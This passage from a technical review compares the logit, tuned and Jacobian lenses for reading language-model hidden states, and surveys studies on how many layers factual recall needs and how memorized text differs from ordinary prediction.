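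The lens also gives some tokens too much probability and others too little, regardless of the text. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over many positions, once for the lens and once for the model's output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages diverged by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of a small Pythia model and one about 75 times its size differ by only 0.0068 bits. This bias can look like promotion. If the lens gives "milk" too little probability in every early layer, whatever the prompt, the word will rise in the lens's predictions as the bias fades, even if the later layers add no information about the phrase.

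Belrose and colleagues give two reasons for these failures. The first is that the outputs of later layers do not average to zero, so a lens that skips those layers omits a constant that the model always adds. The second is representational drift, a gradual change in how successive layers encode the same features. To track it, they compared which directions in the hidden states vary together at each layer. In Pythia 12B, two dimensions with very large variance appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison. With those two removed, the similarity between layers falls smoothly with distance. The last layer often differs sharply from those just before it, which is a problem for a method that decodes every layer as if it were the last.

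These faults probably make the logit lens detect answers too late more often than too early. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares it with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into a separate prompt and has the model put the state's content into words. Over 8,864 reasoning steps, Patchscopes found the correct answer where the logit lens did not in 24.4 percent of cases, and the reverse happened in at most 1.5 percent. However, Patchscopes gives the model more layers to process the state, so some of those answers may have formed only after the transfer.

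The logit lens is therefore well suited to the idiom study's two GPT-2 models, but less so to its BERT models. Belrose and colleagues note that the method mainly suits networks that normalize the input to each component. BERT instead normalizes the residual stream itself after each addition, so its final state is not a plain sum of the layers' outputs.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer before the usual decoding:

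q_l = softmax(W_U Norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

The matrix A_l converts the hidden state into the form the last layer uses, and the vector b_l is the constant that the later layers usually add. In the three-number example, a matrix that adds the third number to the first would turn (0, 1, 4) into (4, 1, 4), and "milk" would rank first at the early layer.

Training leaves the model itself unchanged. It adjusts A_l and b_l to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's final distribution p and the lens reading q_l, averaged over a large amount of text:

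D(p ‖ q_l) = Σ p(w) log(p(w) / q_l(w))

The sum runs over all tokens w and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The matrix starts as the identity, so the tuned lens begins as a logit lens, and training changes it only where that improves the match. Belrose and colleagues trained each lens for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Training all the lenses for one model took less than an hour on eight GPUs.

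The trained lenses predicted text better than the logit lens in every model family tested, and were much less biased. A correction trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only a small loss of accuracy. The loss was larger when the two layers' hidden states varied in less similar ways (the rank correlation between similarity and loss was −0.78), as expected if the encoding changes gradually from layer to layer.

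The choice of lens can change conclusions about saturation. Belrose and colleagues compared the layer at which Pythia 12B settles on an answer with when in training it permanently learned that answer. With the tuned lens, answers that took longer to learn tended to settle in later layers on all 11 tasks, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.66. With the logit lens, the correlation was lower on eight of the tasks and negative on two of those eight. On a task that involves recognizing duplicate questions, it was −0.34 with the logit lens and 0.59 with the tuned lens.

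In one example from Belrose and colleagues, Pythia 12B reads the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*. After "It was the best of times", the tuned lens gives very confident predictions at early layers. Belrose and colleagues suggest that the model has partly memorized the passage. The sentence also repeats its own wording, so some of the confidence may come from copying. Still, the example doesn't fit the idea that a recalled word ranks first for many layers before its probability grows.

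A trained lens could rely on features that the model doesn't use, so Belrose and colleagues ran two causal tests. In one, they searched for the directions in the hidden state whose removal changed the lens reading most, then removed the same directions inside the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions that mattered more to the lens also tended to matter more to the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89. They found no direction that strongly affected the lens but hardly affected the model.

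For the other test, they took the ten most influential directions at each layer of Pythia 160M and replaced the state's values along them with values from another text. They then checked whether the lens reading and the model's output changed in the same way. The changes matched more closely in later layers, and at every layer they matched somewhat more closely for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

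### Can a trained lens run ahead of the model?

The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output in any way a linear map allows. It may therefore output a word that can be inferred from the hidden state but that the model has not yet computed.

A change to the three-number example shows how. Suppose the third number now indicates only that the phrase is a familiar one about a spill, and a later MLP looks up the word by adding 4 to the logit of "milk" whenever the third number exceeds 3. If the third number is always either 0 or 4 in the training text, adding it to the first number predicts the final state perfectly. Training will therefore produce the same correction as before, and the tuned lens will again rank "milk" first at the early layer, although this time the network has not yet retrieved the word.

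Belrose and colleagues reply that they train the lens to match the model's output rather than the true next token, so training doesn't reward it for learning information the model lacks. This keeps the lens from acquiring facts of its own, but it can still learn to predict what later layers will do. Restricting the lens to a linear map helps only a little, because a simple correlation is enough in the example. The causal tests don't rule out the problem either. Removing the third number would prevent the later lookup and change the model's output too, so the lens would pass.

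There is now evidence that tuned lenses show an answer before the model has worked it out. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared lenses on Anthropic's Claude models, with layer numbers rescaled to run from 0 to 100. To answer one prompt with "red", the model first had to identify Mars. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onward. The Jacobian lens, introduced in the same paper, showed "color", then "Mars" and then "red". The tuned lens sometimes showed words like "Mars" too, but at lower ranks.

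That comparison alone could mean that the Jacobian lens is slow, but an intervention makes this less likely. On 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate fact, the researchers replaced either the intermediate concept or the answer with an alternative at different depths. Replacing the intermediate took effect about 17 percent earlier than replacing the answer, so the model apparently uses the intermediate before it has the answer. This test used directions from the Jacobian lens, so it is not fully independent of it.

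In roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens barely changed the state with its matrix, and almost all its advantage over the logit lens came from the bias b_l, which is the same for every text. A good match to the final output at those depths therefore mostly reflects which tokens are likely in general.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know which words a hidden state tends to make the model produce. They started from the Jacobian, a table of derivatives. Each entry gives the effect of a very small change in one number of the state at layer l on one number of the final state. They built the lens in four steps:

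1. Run the model on a text and record its hidden states.
2. Calculate how every number in the final layer's vectors responds to small changes in the hidden state at layer l, both at the same position and at all later ones.
3. Average these derivatives over positions and texts to get one matrix, J_l, for each layer.
4. Multiply a hidden state by J_l and decode the result in the usual way.

In symbols, with t for the position of the hidden state and t′ for a position at or after it,

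J_l = average of ∂h_(L,t′) / ∂h_(l,t)

lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U Norm(J_l h_l))

The average covered 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text similar to pretraining data. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers measured effects on the state just before the last layer, because including that layer sometimes added noise. They suspect the last layer specializes in calibrating the next-token prediction, which would fit the late changes in confidence that other studies report.

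If J_l were the identity matrix, the result would be the logit lens. The average derivative corrects for changes of encoding, as the tuned lens does, but it isn't trained to match the final output. In the original three-number example, a small increase in the third number raises the logit of "milk" by the same amount, so the Jacobian lens ranks "milk" first at the early layer. In the modified example, changing the third number from 4 to 4.01 has no effect because the number is already past the threshold. The derivative is therefore zero, and "milk" stays at the bottom until the later MLP looks it up.

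Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, prefers derivatives mainly because a fitted map captures whatever usually follows from a state, including the results of later computation, whereas a derivative measures the effect of a change too small to set that computation off. The two methods can give very different results. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, compared the best linear prediction of a layer's output with the layer's average derivative in small GPT-2-style models. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none, was 0.44. It rose to 0.98 for artificial bell-curve data with the same averages and covariances, so the gap comes from how irregularly real hidden states are distributed.

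The Jacobian lens also includes effects on later positions, so a word can rank high because the model may output it several tokens later. Nanda points out that versions limited to the current position do only slightly better than the logit lens on the paper's main test, so most of the improvement comes from future tokens. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) analyze the reading mathematically as an expectation over future outputs and find that the nearest outputs dominate.

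### What the middle layers of Claude show

In the first third of Claude's layers, the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise. From about layer 38 to layer 92, it tends to show concepts related to the current task, and in the last few layers it shows the next token instead. The share of positions where the model's next token ranks at the top is near zero in the early layers, rises slowly through the middle, and jumps near the end.

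When Claude Opus 4.5 completed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the intermediate result 21 became the top reading around layer 71. The next result, 42, followed about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, became the top reading only in the final layers. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence that contained "crookedly". Partway through that word, "orange" was the top reading over a range of layers. The ending "edly", which the model was about to write, replaced it only in the final layers.

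These directions affect what the model does. On problems with an unstated intermediate step, removing the intermediate concept's direction from the state changed the output about twice as much when the direction came from the Jacobian lens as when it came from the logit lens or the tuned lens. Barez and colleagues consider this a practical advantage, since the other two lenses are mainly tools for reading.

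The late arrival of the output token is harder to interpret. Through most of the network, the Jacobian lens is the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a strength, because they want to see the steps that lead to an answer. But it also means that the model may already have retrieved "milk" even if the word ranks low in the middle layers. Other words might rank higher because the state makes the model more likely to say them later.

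Recall may also take routes that this lens doesn't show well. The lens averages over all kinds of text, so it favors directions that have a similar effect in many contexts. A direction that leads to "milk" only after "crying over spilt" would contribute almost nothing to the average. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, that the lens favors directions along which small changes grow coherently. Nanda similarly expects that if one specific circuit writes a concept and another reads it, the concept may not use the shared direction that the lens finds.

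An ablation suggests that only some recall depends on the directions the Jacobian lens identifies. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest of these directions at each position through a band of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to output. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions hardly changed, but scores on TriviaQA, where the model must produce the answer itself, fell substantially.

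The researchers list several other limits. The lens can show only concepts that are single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up as "black". Some readings make no sense to people. The noise in the early layers could mean that these layers hold no words yet, or that they do and the lens can't decode them. The researchers also drew the boundary between intermediate concepts and output tokens after looking at the data, without a principled definition.

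It is also unclear how well the method works in GPT-2, the source of most of the idiom results. Nanda replicated the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B. But *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, a 2026 forum post by a self-described beginner, reports that the Jacobian lens ranked the model's next token worse than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Gurnee and colleagues would predict poor next-token ranks, but the Jacobian lens also did worse on tokens one to five places further on, where it should have an advantage. The post used at most 150 sequences to build the lens, though Gurnee and colleagues got good results on Claude with as few as ten.

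The post's more useful result about the logit lens concerns a fixed bonus that GPT-2's final decoding step gives each token regardless of the text. Common tokens tend to get larger bonuses. At the earliest layer of GPT-2 small, the model's next token had a median rank of 43 with the bonus and 910 without it. The bonus comes from the offset in the final normalization, which the idiom study leaves out of its lens. Part of the long climb in rank in that study may therefore be due to the choice of decoder, but nobody has repeated the measurement on idioms.

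### When do the layers write the output token?

Another approach measures what each layer adds to the stream, instead of decoding the stream's full contents. Oskin trained nine 12-layer models the size of GPT-2 small, identical except for their random starting points, and analyzed the five that trained successfully. For each attention and MLP output, Oskin calculated the logits it would produce alone and the angle between those logits and the model's final ones. An angle of 0° means the output raises and lowers the tokens' logits in the same proportions as the final prediction, and 90° means it neither helps nor hurts that prediction overall.

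Attention outputs were at 75° to 96° to the direction of the final prediction at every layer. MLP outputs stayed near 85° through most of the network, then fell to about 55° over the last four layers. Most of the computation therefore happens in directions largely unrelated to the final prediction, which helps explain why the logit lens shows so little in the middle layers.

Oskin argues that this arrangement protects the prediction. Attention mixes vectors from different positions, so if those vectors carried predictions in the output directions, the predictions would mix too. Oskin tested this by taking the vectors that attention copies and turning them 10° toward the output directions. This increased the model's error 64 times as much as an equally large turn in a random direction. When each position kept its own turned vector instead of mixing it with others, the two turns did about equal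 damage. The experiment helps explain why attention avoids the output directions, but it is a weaker explanation of why MLPs avoid them, since MLPs don't mix vectors between positions. Oskin suggests that MLPs write outside the output directions because the material they work on is already there.

The logit lens shows the output token emerging late in these models. On average, it permanently becomes the top choice at layer 9.2, and for 39 percent of positions this happens only at the last layer. That share is close to the one in the 24-layer GPT-2, where about a third of predictions settle only at the last layer.

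The answer appears late because the last layers add it to the stream. Oskin tested whether these layers only rotate an answer that is already complete by the middle of the network into the output directions. To do this, Oskin found the single rotation that best maps the states at the start of the final stretch onto those at its end. That rotation explained only 38 percent of the change. About 64 percent of the final state was new content that no rotation of the earlier state could supply, and the state became 1.74 times as long, whereas a rotation would have preserved its length. The last few MLPs supply nearly all of the answer's logit, and the final one alone supplies about a third.

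This rules out a simple rotation, but it does not show that the model retrieves the answer late. In the original three-number example, the later MLP adds 4 to the logit of "milk" and leaves the third number unchanged. Oskin's measure counts the 4 as new content, even though the network had identified the word many layers earlier. The measurements show when the model writes a word in the output directions, which can happen long after it retrieves the word.

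The small contribution from attention also seems to conflict with work on facts in the 48-layer GPT-2, where attention outputs often ranked the right answer first. But Oskin's figures come from much smaller models and are averages over ordinary text, most of which requires no fact about a named subject. Oskin also cautions that the results cover only one architecture, size and training corpus.

### Where would each lens end the promotion stage?

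| Lens | What it reads | What it needs | Where it fails | Likely end of promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | What the model would output if later layers added nothing | Only the model | Early layers, and much of GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT-125M | Middle to late layers, such as layer 20 of 36 for idioms in GPT-2 large |
| Tuned lens | The best linear guess at the final output | A trained matrix and vector for each layer | Can skip intermediate steps and report an answer early | Earlier than with the logit lens |
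| Jacobian lens | Words that the state tends to make the model say now or later | Average derivatives for each layer | Early layers, multi-token words and next-token prediction | Often only the last few layers |

Only the logit lens entry comes from tests on memorized idioms. The other two are expectations based on how those lenses behave on other text. Testing them on idioms would take little computing power, and Neuronpedia, an interpretability website, offers Jacobian lenses for 36 open models with up to 70 billion parameters.

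Even if all three lenses showed a word's rank improving before its probability, this would be weak evidence for two separate processes. A single process that steadily increased the word's lead over other words would produce the same delay in every lens.

The lenses are more useful for interpreting a mismatch in the idiom study, where the average rank seems to keep improving in layers where damaging the MLPs no longer changes the answer. If early layers store the word in a form that the logit lens can't decode, the rank will lag behind the retrieval. Several later components would then have to together write the word into the output directions. A tuned lens could show whether the word is already recoverable at the depth where the damage stops mattering, but confirming that the model uses that stored form would require intervening on the direction that holds it.

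## How much of the network does a recalled token need?

The layer at which a word becomes the top prediction depends on the word as well as on the lens. "The" may rank first after a few layers, while the first token of a long name may need most of the network. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues measured these differences in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, a 2025 paper revised in March 2026, by applying the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They call the pattern they found "guess-then-refine".

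### Common words lead at first

The researchers cut passages of English Wikipedia at random points and recorded which token the lens ranked first after each layer. They grouped these tokens by how common they are. The ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of the text.

In Pythia-6.9B, those ten tokens ranked first at more than 75 percent of positions after layer 1, but at only about a third of positions at the output. Almost 80 percent of these early leaders had lost first place by the final layer. Much of this turnover follows from the drop in their share, since going from 75 to 33 percent requires at least 56 percent of them to lose first place. Early leaders from outside the thousand most common tokens lost first place even more often, in nearly all cases.

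Gupta and colleagues attribute the pattern to a lack of information. After one layer, little context has reached the prediction position and the middle MLPs have not yet supplied any stored facts, so the best guess is a common word.

It is less clear whether this guess comes from the model or the lens. With the logit lens, the top-ranked tokens in early layers are mostly rare ones, which the researchers attribute to that lens's poor performance in those layers. The tuned lens has the opposite problem. When a hidden state contains almost no information about the next word, the tuned lens should rank common words first, as it seemed to do in Claude's early layers, even if no layer has promoted them.

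The researchers ran two checks for bias in the lens. First, they compared each token's average probability under the lens with its average probability at the output. These matched, so the lens does not overrate common tokens. They then retrained the lens with the weight of "the" in the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent leader in the early layers.

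The second check is good evidence that the effect doesn't come from how often a token appeared in the lens's training data, although it covers only one token. The first check is weaker, because a lens that relied on general word frequencies would pass it too. The safest reading of "guess" is therefore that the early hidden state reveals little. Giving the lens an average hidden state, with no information about any particular text, would show how many of the guesses come from the lens alone.

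### The first token of an answer takes longest

For factual recall, Gupta and colleagues used MQuAKE, a dataset of 9,218 facts. They kept the answers that each model got right, sorted them by length in tokens, and found the average layer at which the lens first ranked each token at the top. Both models in this table have 32 layers:

| Token | Pythia-6.9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The only token of a one-token answer | About layer 15 | About layer 20 |
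| The first token of a longer answer | About layer 25 | About layer 25 |

Later tokens of an answer become the top prediction at earlier layers. For three-token answers in Pythia, this happens around layer 27 for the first token, layer 20 for the second and layer 12 for the third.

This order makes sense for an answer such as "New York City". To produce "New" after "The Statue of Liberty is located in", the model has to recall where the statue is. Once "New" is part of the input, "York" is a likely next word in almost any text, so predicting it depends more on completing a familiar name than on recalling a fact.

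The number of prompts behind each average supports this reading. Pythia predicted the first token correctly for only 353 two-token answers but the second token for 2,085, so it could evidently finish many answers that it could not start. The two averages also cover largely different facts, so they don't compare the first and second tokens of the same set of answers.

Behavioral tests on other models also indicate that the start of an answer is the hard part. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer to questions they had got wrong. For answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. A random first token lowered accuracy. But the correct token gives away part of the answer, so a model could sometimes use it to work out a name it had not linked to the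 question. To control for this, the researchers compared correct first tokens with wrong ones of the same answer type and prior probability. The models continued the correct ones more confidently, which suggests that they had stored at least some of the facts they failed to produce.

The first token of a long answer needs more layers than a one-token answer, and this is harder to explain. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model has to predict the rest of the answer before it can produce the first token. A simpler possibility is that long answers are rarer names. Tokenizers give common strings a single token and split up the others, so answer length partly measures how rare the answer is.

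The models' mistakes fit the simpler explanation better. Gupta and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 2.5, to pick out wrong answers that still stated a fact, such as "New York" for the capital of the United States. Later tokens again tended to appear at earlier layers than first tokens, but long wrong answers no longer needed more layers than one-token wrong answers. If anticipating the rest of a name took extra layers, long wrong answers should have needed them too. Wrong answers may often be well-known names, which would remove the difference in familiarity between long and one-token answers. The researchers instead propose that recalling a wrong fact takes less effort. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

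The tuned lens can reveal an answer before the model has computed it, so these depths need to be checked by intervening on the model. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) used activation patching at the prediction position, for example to see whether copying in a state from a prompt about Japan's capital would make the model answer "Tokyo" to a question about France's. In Llama 3 8B, layer 20 was the first tested layer at which such swaps worked in more than 40 percent of cases, and it is also where the lens first shows one-token answers. This agreement is encouraging but approximate, because Agarwal tested only every second layer and the prompts asked for plurals and verb tenses as well as facts.

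Function words seem to need far less of the network. When Pythia-6.9B or Llama 3 8B predicts a determiner such as "the", the lens first ranks it at the top around layer 5 on average. For nouns, verbs and adjectives, the average is close to layer 20. Part of this gap comes from the early layers' preference for common words. If the lens ranked "the" first at every position after one layer, it would seem to predict every "the" correctly without using the context.

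Gupta and colleagues also recorded the layer at which each token became the top prediction for the last time, and function words still did so at the earliest layers. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because a default guess that happens to be right may remain the top prediction throughout. The late arrival of a rare name is better evidence about computation, since a rare name can't be the default guess.

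### Three phases, with a middle that grows

Gupta and colleagues followed the words that the tuned lens produces. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, looked instead at the corrections the lens has to make. They trained lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and divided each network into phases in four steps:

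1. At each layer, find the directions in the hidden state that the lens's matrix corrects most strongly. The researchers kept the top 5, 10 or 15 percent.
2. Compare the directions at neighboring layers. A score of 1 means that they span the same space, and 0 means that the two spaces are at right angles.
3. Plot the score against depth. In all eight models it rises, levels off and then falls.
4. Split the curve at the middle layer. In each half, draw a straight line between the curve's endpoints and mark the layer where the curve is farthest from that line.

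The two marked layers are the boundaries. The researchers call the phases "seeding multiplexing", "hoisting overriding" and "focal convergence". The last two columns of this table show how often each lens ranks the model's final token first:

| Phase | Average share of layers | What happens to the hidden state | Tuned lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeding | 19.8% | It spreads over more and more directions | Rises from about 20% to 35% | About 1% |
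| Hoisting | 59.0% | The number of directions stays steady while one candidate pulls ahead | Rises to about 56% | 3–10% |
| Convergence | 21.2% | Large updates in a few directions make the leading token readable by the unembedding | Rises further | 30–50% |

The starting figure of 20 percent is close to the result for Pythia, where about 80 percent of the common tokens that ranked first in early layers were later replaced. Lombardo and colleagues take the figure as a sign that the right candidate is often present from the first layer, while Gupta and colleagues treat the same kind of early success as a statistical guess. The figure alone isn't enough to tell which interpretation is correct, because common words are often the right answer.

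The extra layers in deeper models mostly lengthen the middle phase. In Qwen2.5, every ten extra layers add about nine to the middle phase, one to the first and none to the last. In OLMo2, they add about six to the middle phase, three to the first and one to the last.

Lombardo and colleagues explain this by what each phase does. The first phase fills the hidden state with candidates until the state uses about as many directions as it ever will. The last phase converts the leading candidate into a form the unembedding can read. Both tasks are about the same size in a 28-layer model as in a 64-layer one. Choosing between candidates has no fixed endpoint, because additional layers can bring in more evidence or weigh it in smaller steps.

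Logit lens measurements support the idea that the final phase has a fixed length. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found the layer where the lens's divergence from the final output falls below half its maximum. On a set of commonsense questions, the 28-layer Qwen2.5 models had two to seven layers left at that point, and the 64-layer models had three to five.

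A comparison of two Qwen2.5 models is harder to reconcile with outer phases of fixed length. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of a 48-layer model from those of a 28-layer one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the deeper model had stretched the same computation evenly over more layers. If the outer phases had a fixed length, the best matches should depart from this pattern near both ends, but only by a few layers, which could easily be missed. In either case, the extra layers mostly continue work that the shallower model already does.

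The boundaries deserve some caution because the detection method always returns two of them, one in each half of the network, even if the curve is a smooth hump with no distinct phases. Lombardo and colleagues showed that curves with a single peak fit their data well, but a single peak does not imply three phases. The tuned lens's accuracy also rises continuously across both boundaries.

The drop in the last part of the curve may also be partly an artifact. The lens correction gets smaller in layers closer to the output, and the strongest directions in a very small correction may be mostly noise, which would make neighboring layers look less alike.

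Measurements that don't depend on the corrections give the last phase better support. In this phase, layer updates grow up to ten times larger, MLP outputs dominate, and the logit lens begins to show the answer. This agrees with the 12-layer models in which the last few MLPs supplied nearly all of the answer's logit. However, Lombardo and colleagues ran no interventions and used general text, so the shares in the table don't measure factual recall.

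### Do harder problems use more layers?

If most of a deep network is for choosing between candidates, a harder choice might use more of its layers. A standard transformer runs every layer for every token, so it can't add layers for a hard problem. In this context, researchers use "adaptive depth" to mean that the answer to a harder problem forms in later layers, or that more layers contribute to it.

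Csordás, Manning and Potts found no sign of this in Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time over the first part of a text and measured how much this changed the computation for later tokens. They combined the effects into a depth score,

d = Σ l · e_l / Σ e_l

where l is the layer's number and e_l is the effect of skipping it. The score rises when later layers matter more. It stayed about the same across the difficulty levels of a mathematics dataset, and it did not grow with the number of facts that a question required the model to chain together. Each level had only 20 examples.

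Hu and colleagues reached the same conclusion for Qwen2.5 models on commonsense questions, school mathematics and competition mathematics. Models trained to write out long chains of reasoning did not use more of their depth. The researchers admit their measures are unstable. For one small model, the halfway point was layer 20 on commonsense questions, layer 1 on school mathematics and layer 24 on competition mathematics.

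The family-story experiments by Curth and colleagues give some evidence for the opposing view. Each story links two to ten relations, and the answer is always a single token. In the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen models with about 7 billion parameters, the right answer began to emerge several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Smaller models showed little difference.

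The researchers also changed one relation in a story and used activation patching to follow the change through the network. In longer stories, information about the relation spread to later tokens at earlier layers. Most models therefore handled longer chains partly by starting to combine the relations sooner. Measuring only when the answer appears would not show this.

Training on the task made the effect clearer. Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories. When they updated every weight, the answers to harder stories emerged in later layers, and the models used many more layers to move information between tokens. They also lost their general language ability and did worse on chains longer than those in training. A lighter method that adjusted only the attention components preserved the models' language ability. With this method, the lens showed no link between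 depth and difficulty, but patching still showed that longer chains used more layers.

Ordinary language modeling may therefore limit how flexibly a network can use its layers. Consistent with this, Csordás and colleagues report that small models they trained from scratch on mathematics used more layers for later steps of a calculation, although the large pretrained models did not.

The studies that found no adaptation also averaged over all the tokens of an answer, while Curth and colleagues required a one-token answer. In a written solution to a competition problem, most tokens are no harder than those in an easy problem, because the model has already written the earlier steps. A model can handle a harder problem by writing more steps instead of using more layers for each token. Requiring a one-token answer rules this out, which makes the test by Curth and colleagues more sensitive, although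 it covers only one artificial task.

A third approach runs each hidden state through the model's last few layers before decoding it. In *HyperLens*, Lu, Fan and Xu (2026) tested eight models on four pairs of easier and harder datasets. Confidence usually stayed low through more layers on the harder datasets, a gap that the plain logit lens barely showed. But their score adds up the shortfall in confidence over many layers, so it also rises if the model is less sure at every depth. They also chose the number of added layers that gave the largest gap between easy and hard tasks. These results are therefore weak evidence that harder problems need more layers.

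It is well established that the number of layers needed for recall differs between tokens, but not that it differs between problems. It also depends on the model. In the six open models that Hu compared on the same prompts, the share of tokens whose top prediction settled in the last quarter of the layers ranged from 33 percent in Llama 3.1 8B to 85 percent in gpt-oss-20B.

### Should "promotion, then sharpening" become "guess, narrow, commit"?

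Promotion and sharpening both track a single token, which the researcher picks after seeing the output. They can't show which words ranked highest before it or what those words had in common. The newer studies suggest a fuller description, in which common words rank highest at first, a set of suitable candidates then replaces them, and one of those candidates ends up ranked first.

Narrowing has the best causal evidence. Gupta and colleagues gave their models multiple-choice questions and found that the permitted answers rose to the top of the ranking in roughly the first half of the network, and later layers sorted them. They then took a hidden state from a question with the options "positive" and "negative" and inserted it into a question with the options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when the swap was made in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it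 was made in a late one. In three of the four models, all but Llama 3 8B, this switch came near the depth that the tuned lens had predicted.

Agarwal found a similar order in recall. In one experiment, Agarwal inserted a state from a prompt about the language of Japan into a prompt about the capital of France. States from middle layers tended to produce "French", while states from late layers produced "Japanese". So in the middle layers, the state at the prediction position already determined that the answer would be a language, but the country still came from the rest of the prompt.

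In Llama 3 8B, the relation began to control the output at layer 10 and the entity at layer 20. Across the four models Agarwal tested, the gap between the two was 10 to 16 layers, or 4 to 10 with a stricter threshold for success. This fits the additive account of recall in Pythia, in which relation heads and subject heads are separate.

Logit-lens results for ordinary generation are consistent with this. In Hu's six models, the distribution became concentrated on fewer tokens around the middle of the network, before the top token stopped changing. This doesn't prove that narrowing is a separate process, because steady growth in one token's lead would also concentrate the distribution. The swaps are stronger evidence because they show that the network determines the category and the particular answer at different depths.

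The new terms don't match the old ones exactly. Promotion can continue through most of the narrowing, and the leading token's probability may start to grow well before the model commits. "Commit" is also ambiguous. In Agarwal's experiments, the entity began to determine the answer between 63 and 89 percent of the way through the layers, while Lombardo and colleagues' last phase begins at about 79 percent on average and concerns the form in which the network writes the answer.

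For facts, "narrow, then commit" describes the computation better than "promotion, then sharpening", though the second phrase is still useful for describing how one token's rank and probability change. "Guess" is less useful, since much of the apparent guessing may be an artifact of the lens.

It is still unclear whether models narrow the candidates before completing an idiom. "Crying over spilt" contains no separate relation that limits the answer to drinks. If the model narrows the candidates first, "wine" and "water" should rise along with "milk" and then fall behind. If it recognizes the phrase as a whole, "milk" should rise without them. The idiom study tracked only the final token, so its curves would look the same in both cases.

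## Do the two stages distinguish memory from ordinary prediction?

The idiom study's averages can support the claim that memorized tokens first rise in rank and then gain probability. A stronger claim is that other tokens do not follow this pattern. The strongest is that the pattern can identify memory in a single case, so that someone examining a model's layers could tell whether it had recalled an answer or worked it out. These two claims also depend on how the curves look for tokens that a model predicts without memory.

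### Ordinary text also has a late burst

*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* makes the broadest comparison, covering 20 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Chen, Han and Miyao chose six model families whose training data is public: Pythia, OpenLLaMA, StarCoder and three generations of OLMo. They gave each model 32 tokens from a training text and had it generate the next 32, always taking the most probable token. A sequence counts as memorized if all 32 generated tokens match the original, and as unmemorized if none do.

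The logit lens curves have the same general shape for memorized and unmemorized text. Probability rises slowly through the early layers, then sharply in the later ones. Memorized tokens reach a much higher final probability, often by more than 0.5, and become highly predictable well before the last layer. The curves presumably track the model's own output, since on unmemorized text the true next token is one the model got wrong. Chen and colleagues conclude that the sharp rise is mainly a general feature of how models produce output.

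This is strong evidence against the claim that only memorized tokens gain their probability late. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that memorized tokens go through two stages, because they also have the late burst. But the study tracks probability, not rank, so it can't show whether a token had already reached the top of the ranking before the burst, or whether memorized and ordinary tokens climb the ranking differently.

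Memory alone may not explain the higher probability of memorized tokens. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, 75 percent of the memorized sequences came from sources classed as structural, such as code, and only 5.5 percent from free text. The tokens in memorized sequences also tend to be more frequent.

Some recited tokens don't require memory. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, trained pairs of Pythia models that differed only in whether their training data included certain passages. The model that hadn't seen a passage still predicted about 25 percent of the tokens that the other model recited. A curve averaged over a whole recitation therefore mixes recall with ordinary prediction, which could make memorized and unmemorized text look more alike than they are.

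To find components that memory depends on, Chen and colleagues also added random noise to the residual stream at the first layer and compared the attention heads with those in a clean run. The heads differed most in the early layers and became more alike later, so the network removes some of the noise. The network recovered less on memorized sequences, and the researchers infer that recitation relies on more sensitive pathways. Recovery may instead be weaker because noise garbles the cue and the model switches from recalling a particular string to ordinary prediction, which it was already doing on unmemorized text.

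In another test, the researchers replaced one head's output at a time with the average of the other heads in its layer and counted how many recited tokens changed. Within one kind of text, the most important fifth of the heads overlapped by 58 to 97 percent from one passage to another. Between different kinds of text, the overlap was only 14 to 29 percent in most models, compared with 11 percent for heads chosen at random. A few heads mattered everywhere. They made up about 1.4 percent of all heads in the largest OLMo 3 model, and in the two models the researchers mapped, these heads were most common in the early to middle layers.

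Chen and colleagues propose, based on these results, a two-stage mechanism in which early layers prepare and route the information needed for exact recitation and later layers turn it into output probabilities. These stages resemble promotion and sharpening, but they are defined by when the information becomes available rather than by the token's rank. The researchers ran the head test only on memorized sequences, so it doesn't show that the early stage is specific to memory. Replacing the same heads might damage ordinary predictions just as much.

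### Right and wrong answers follow similar curves

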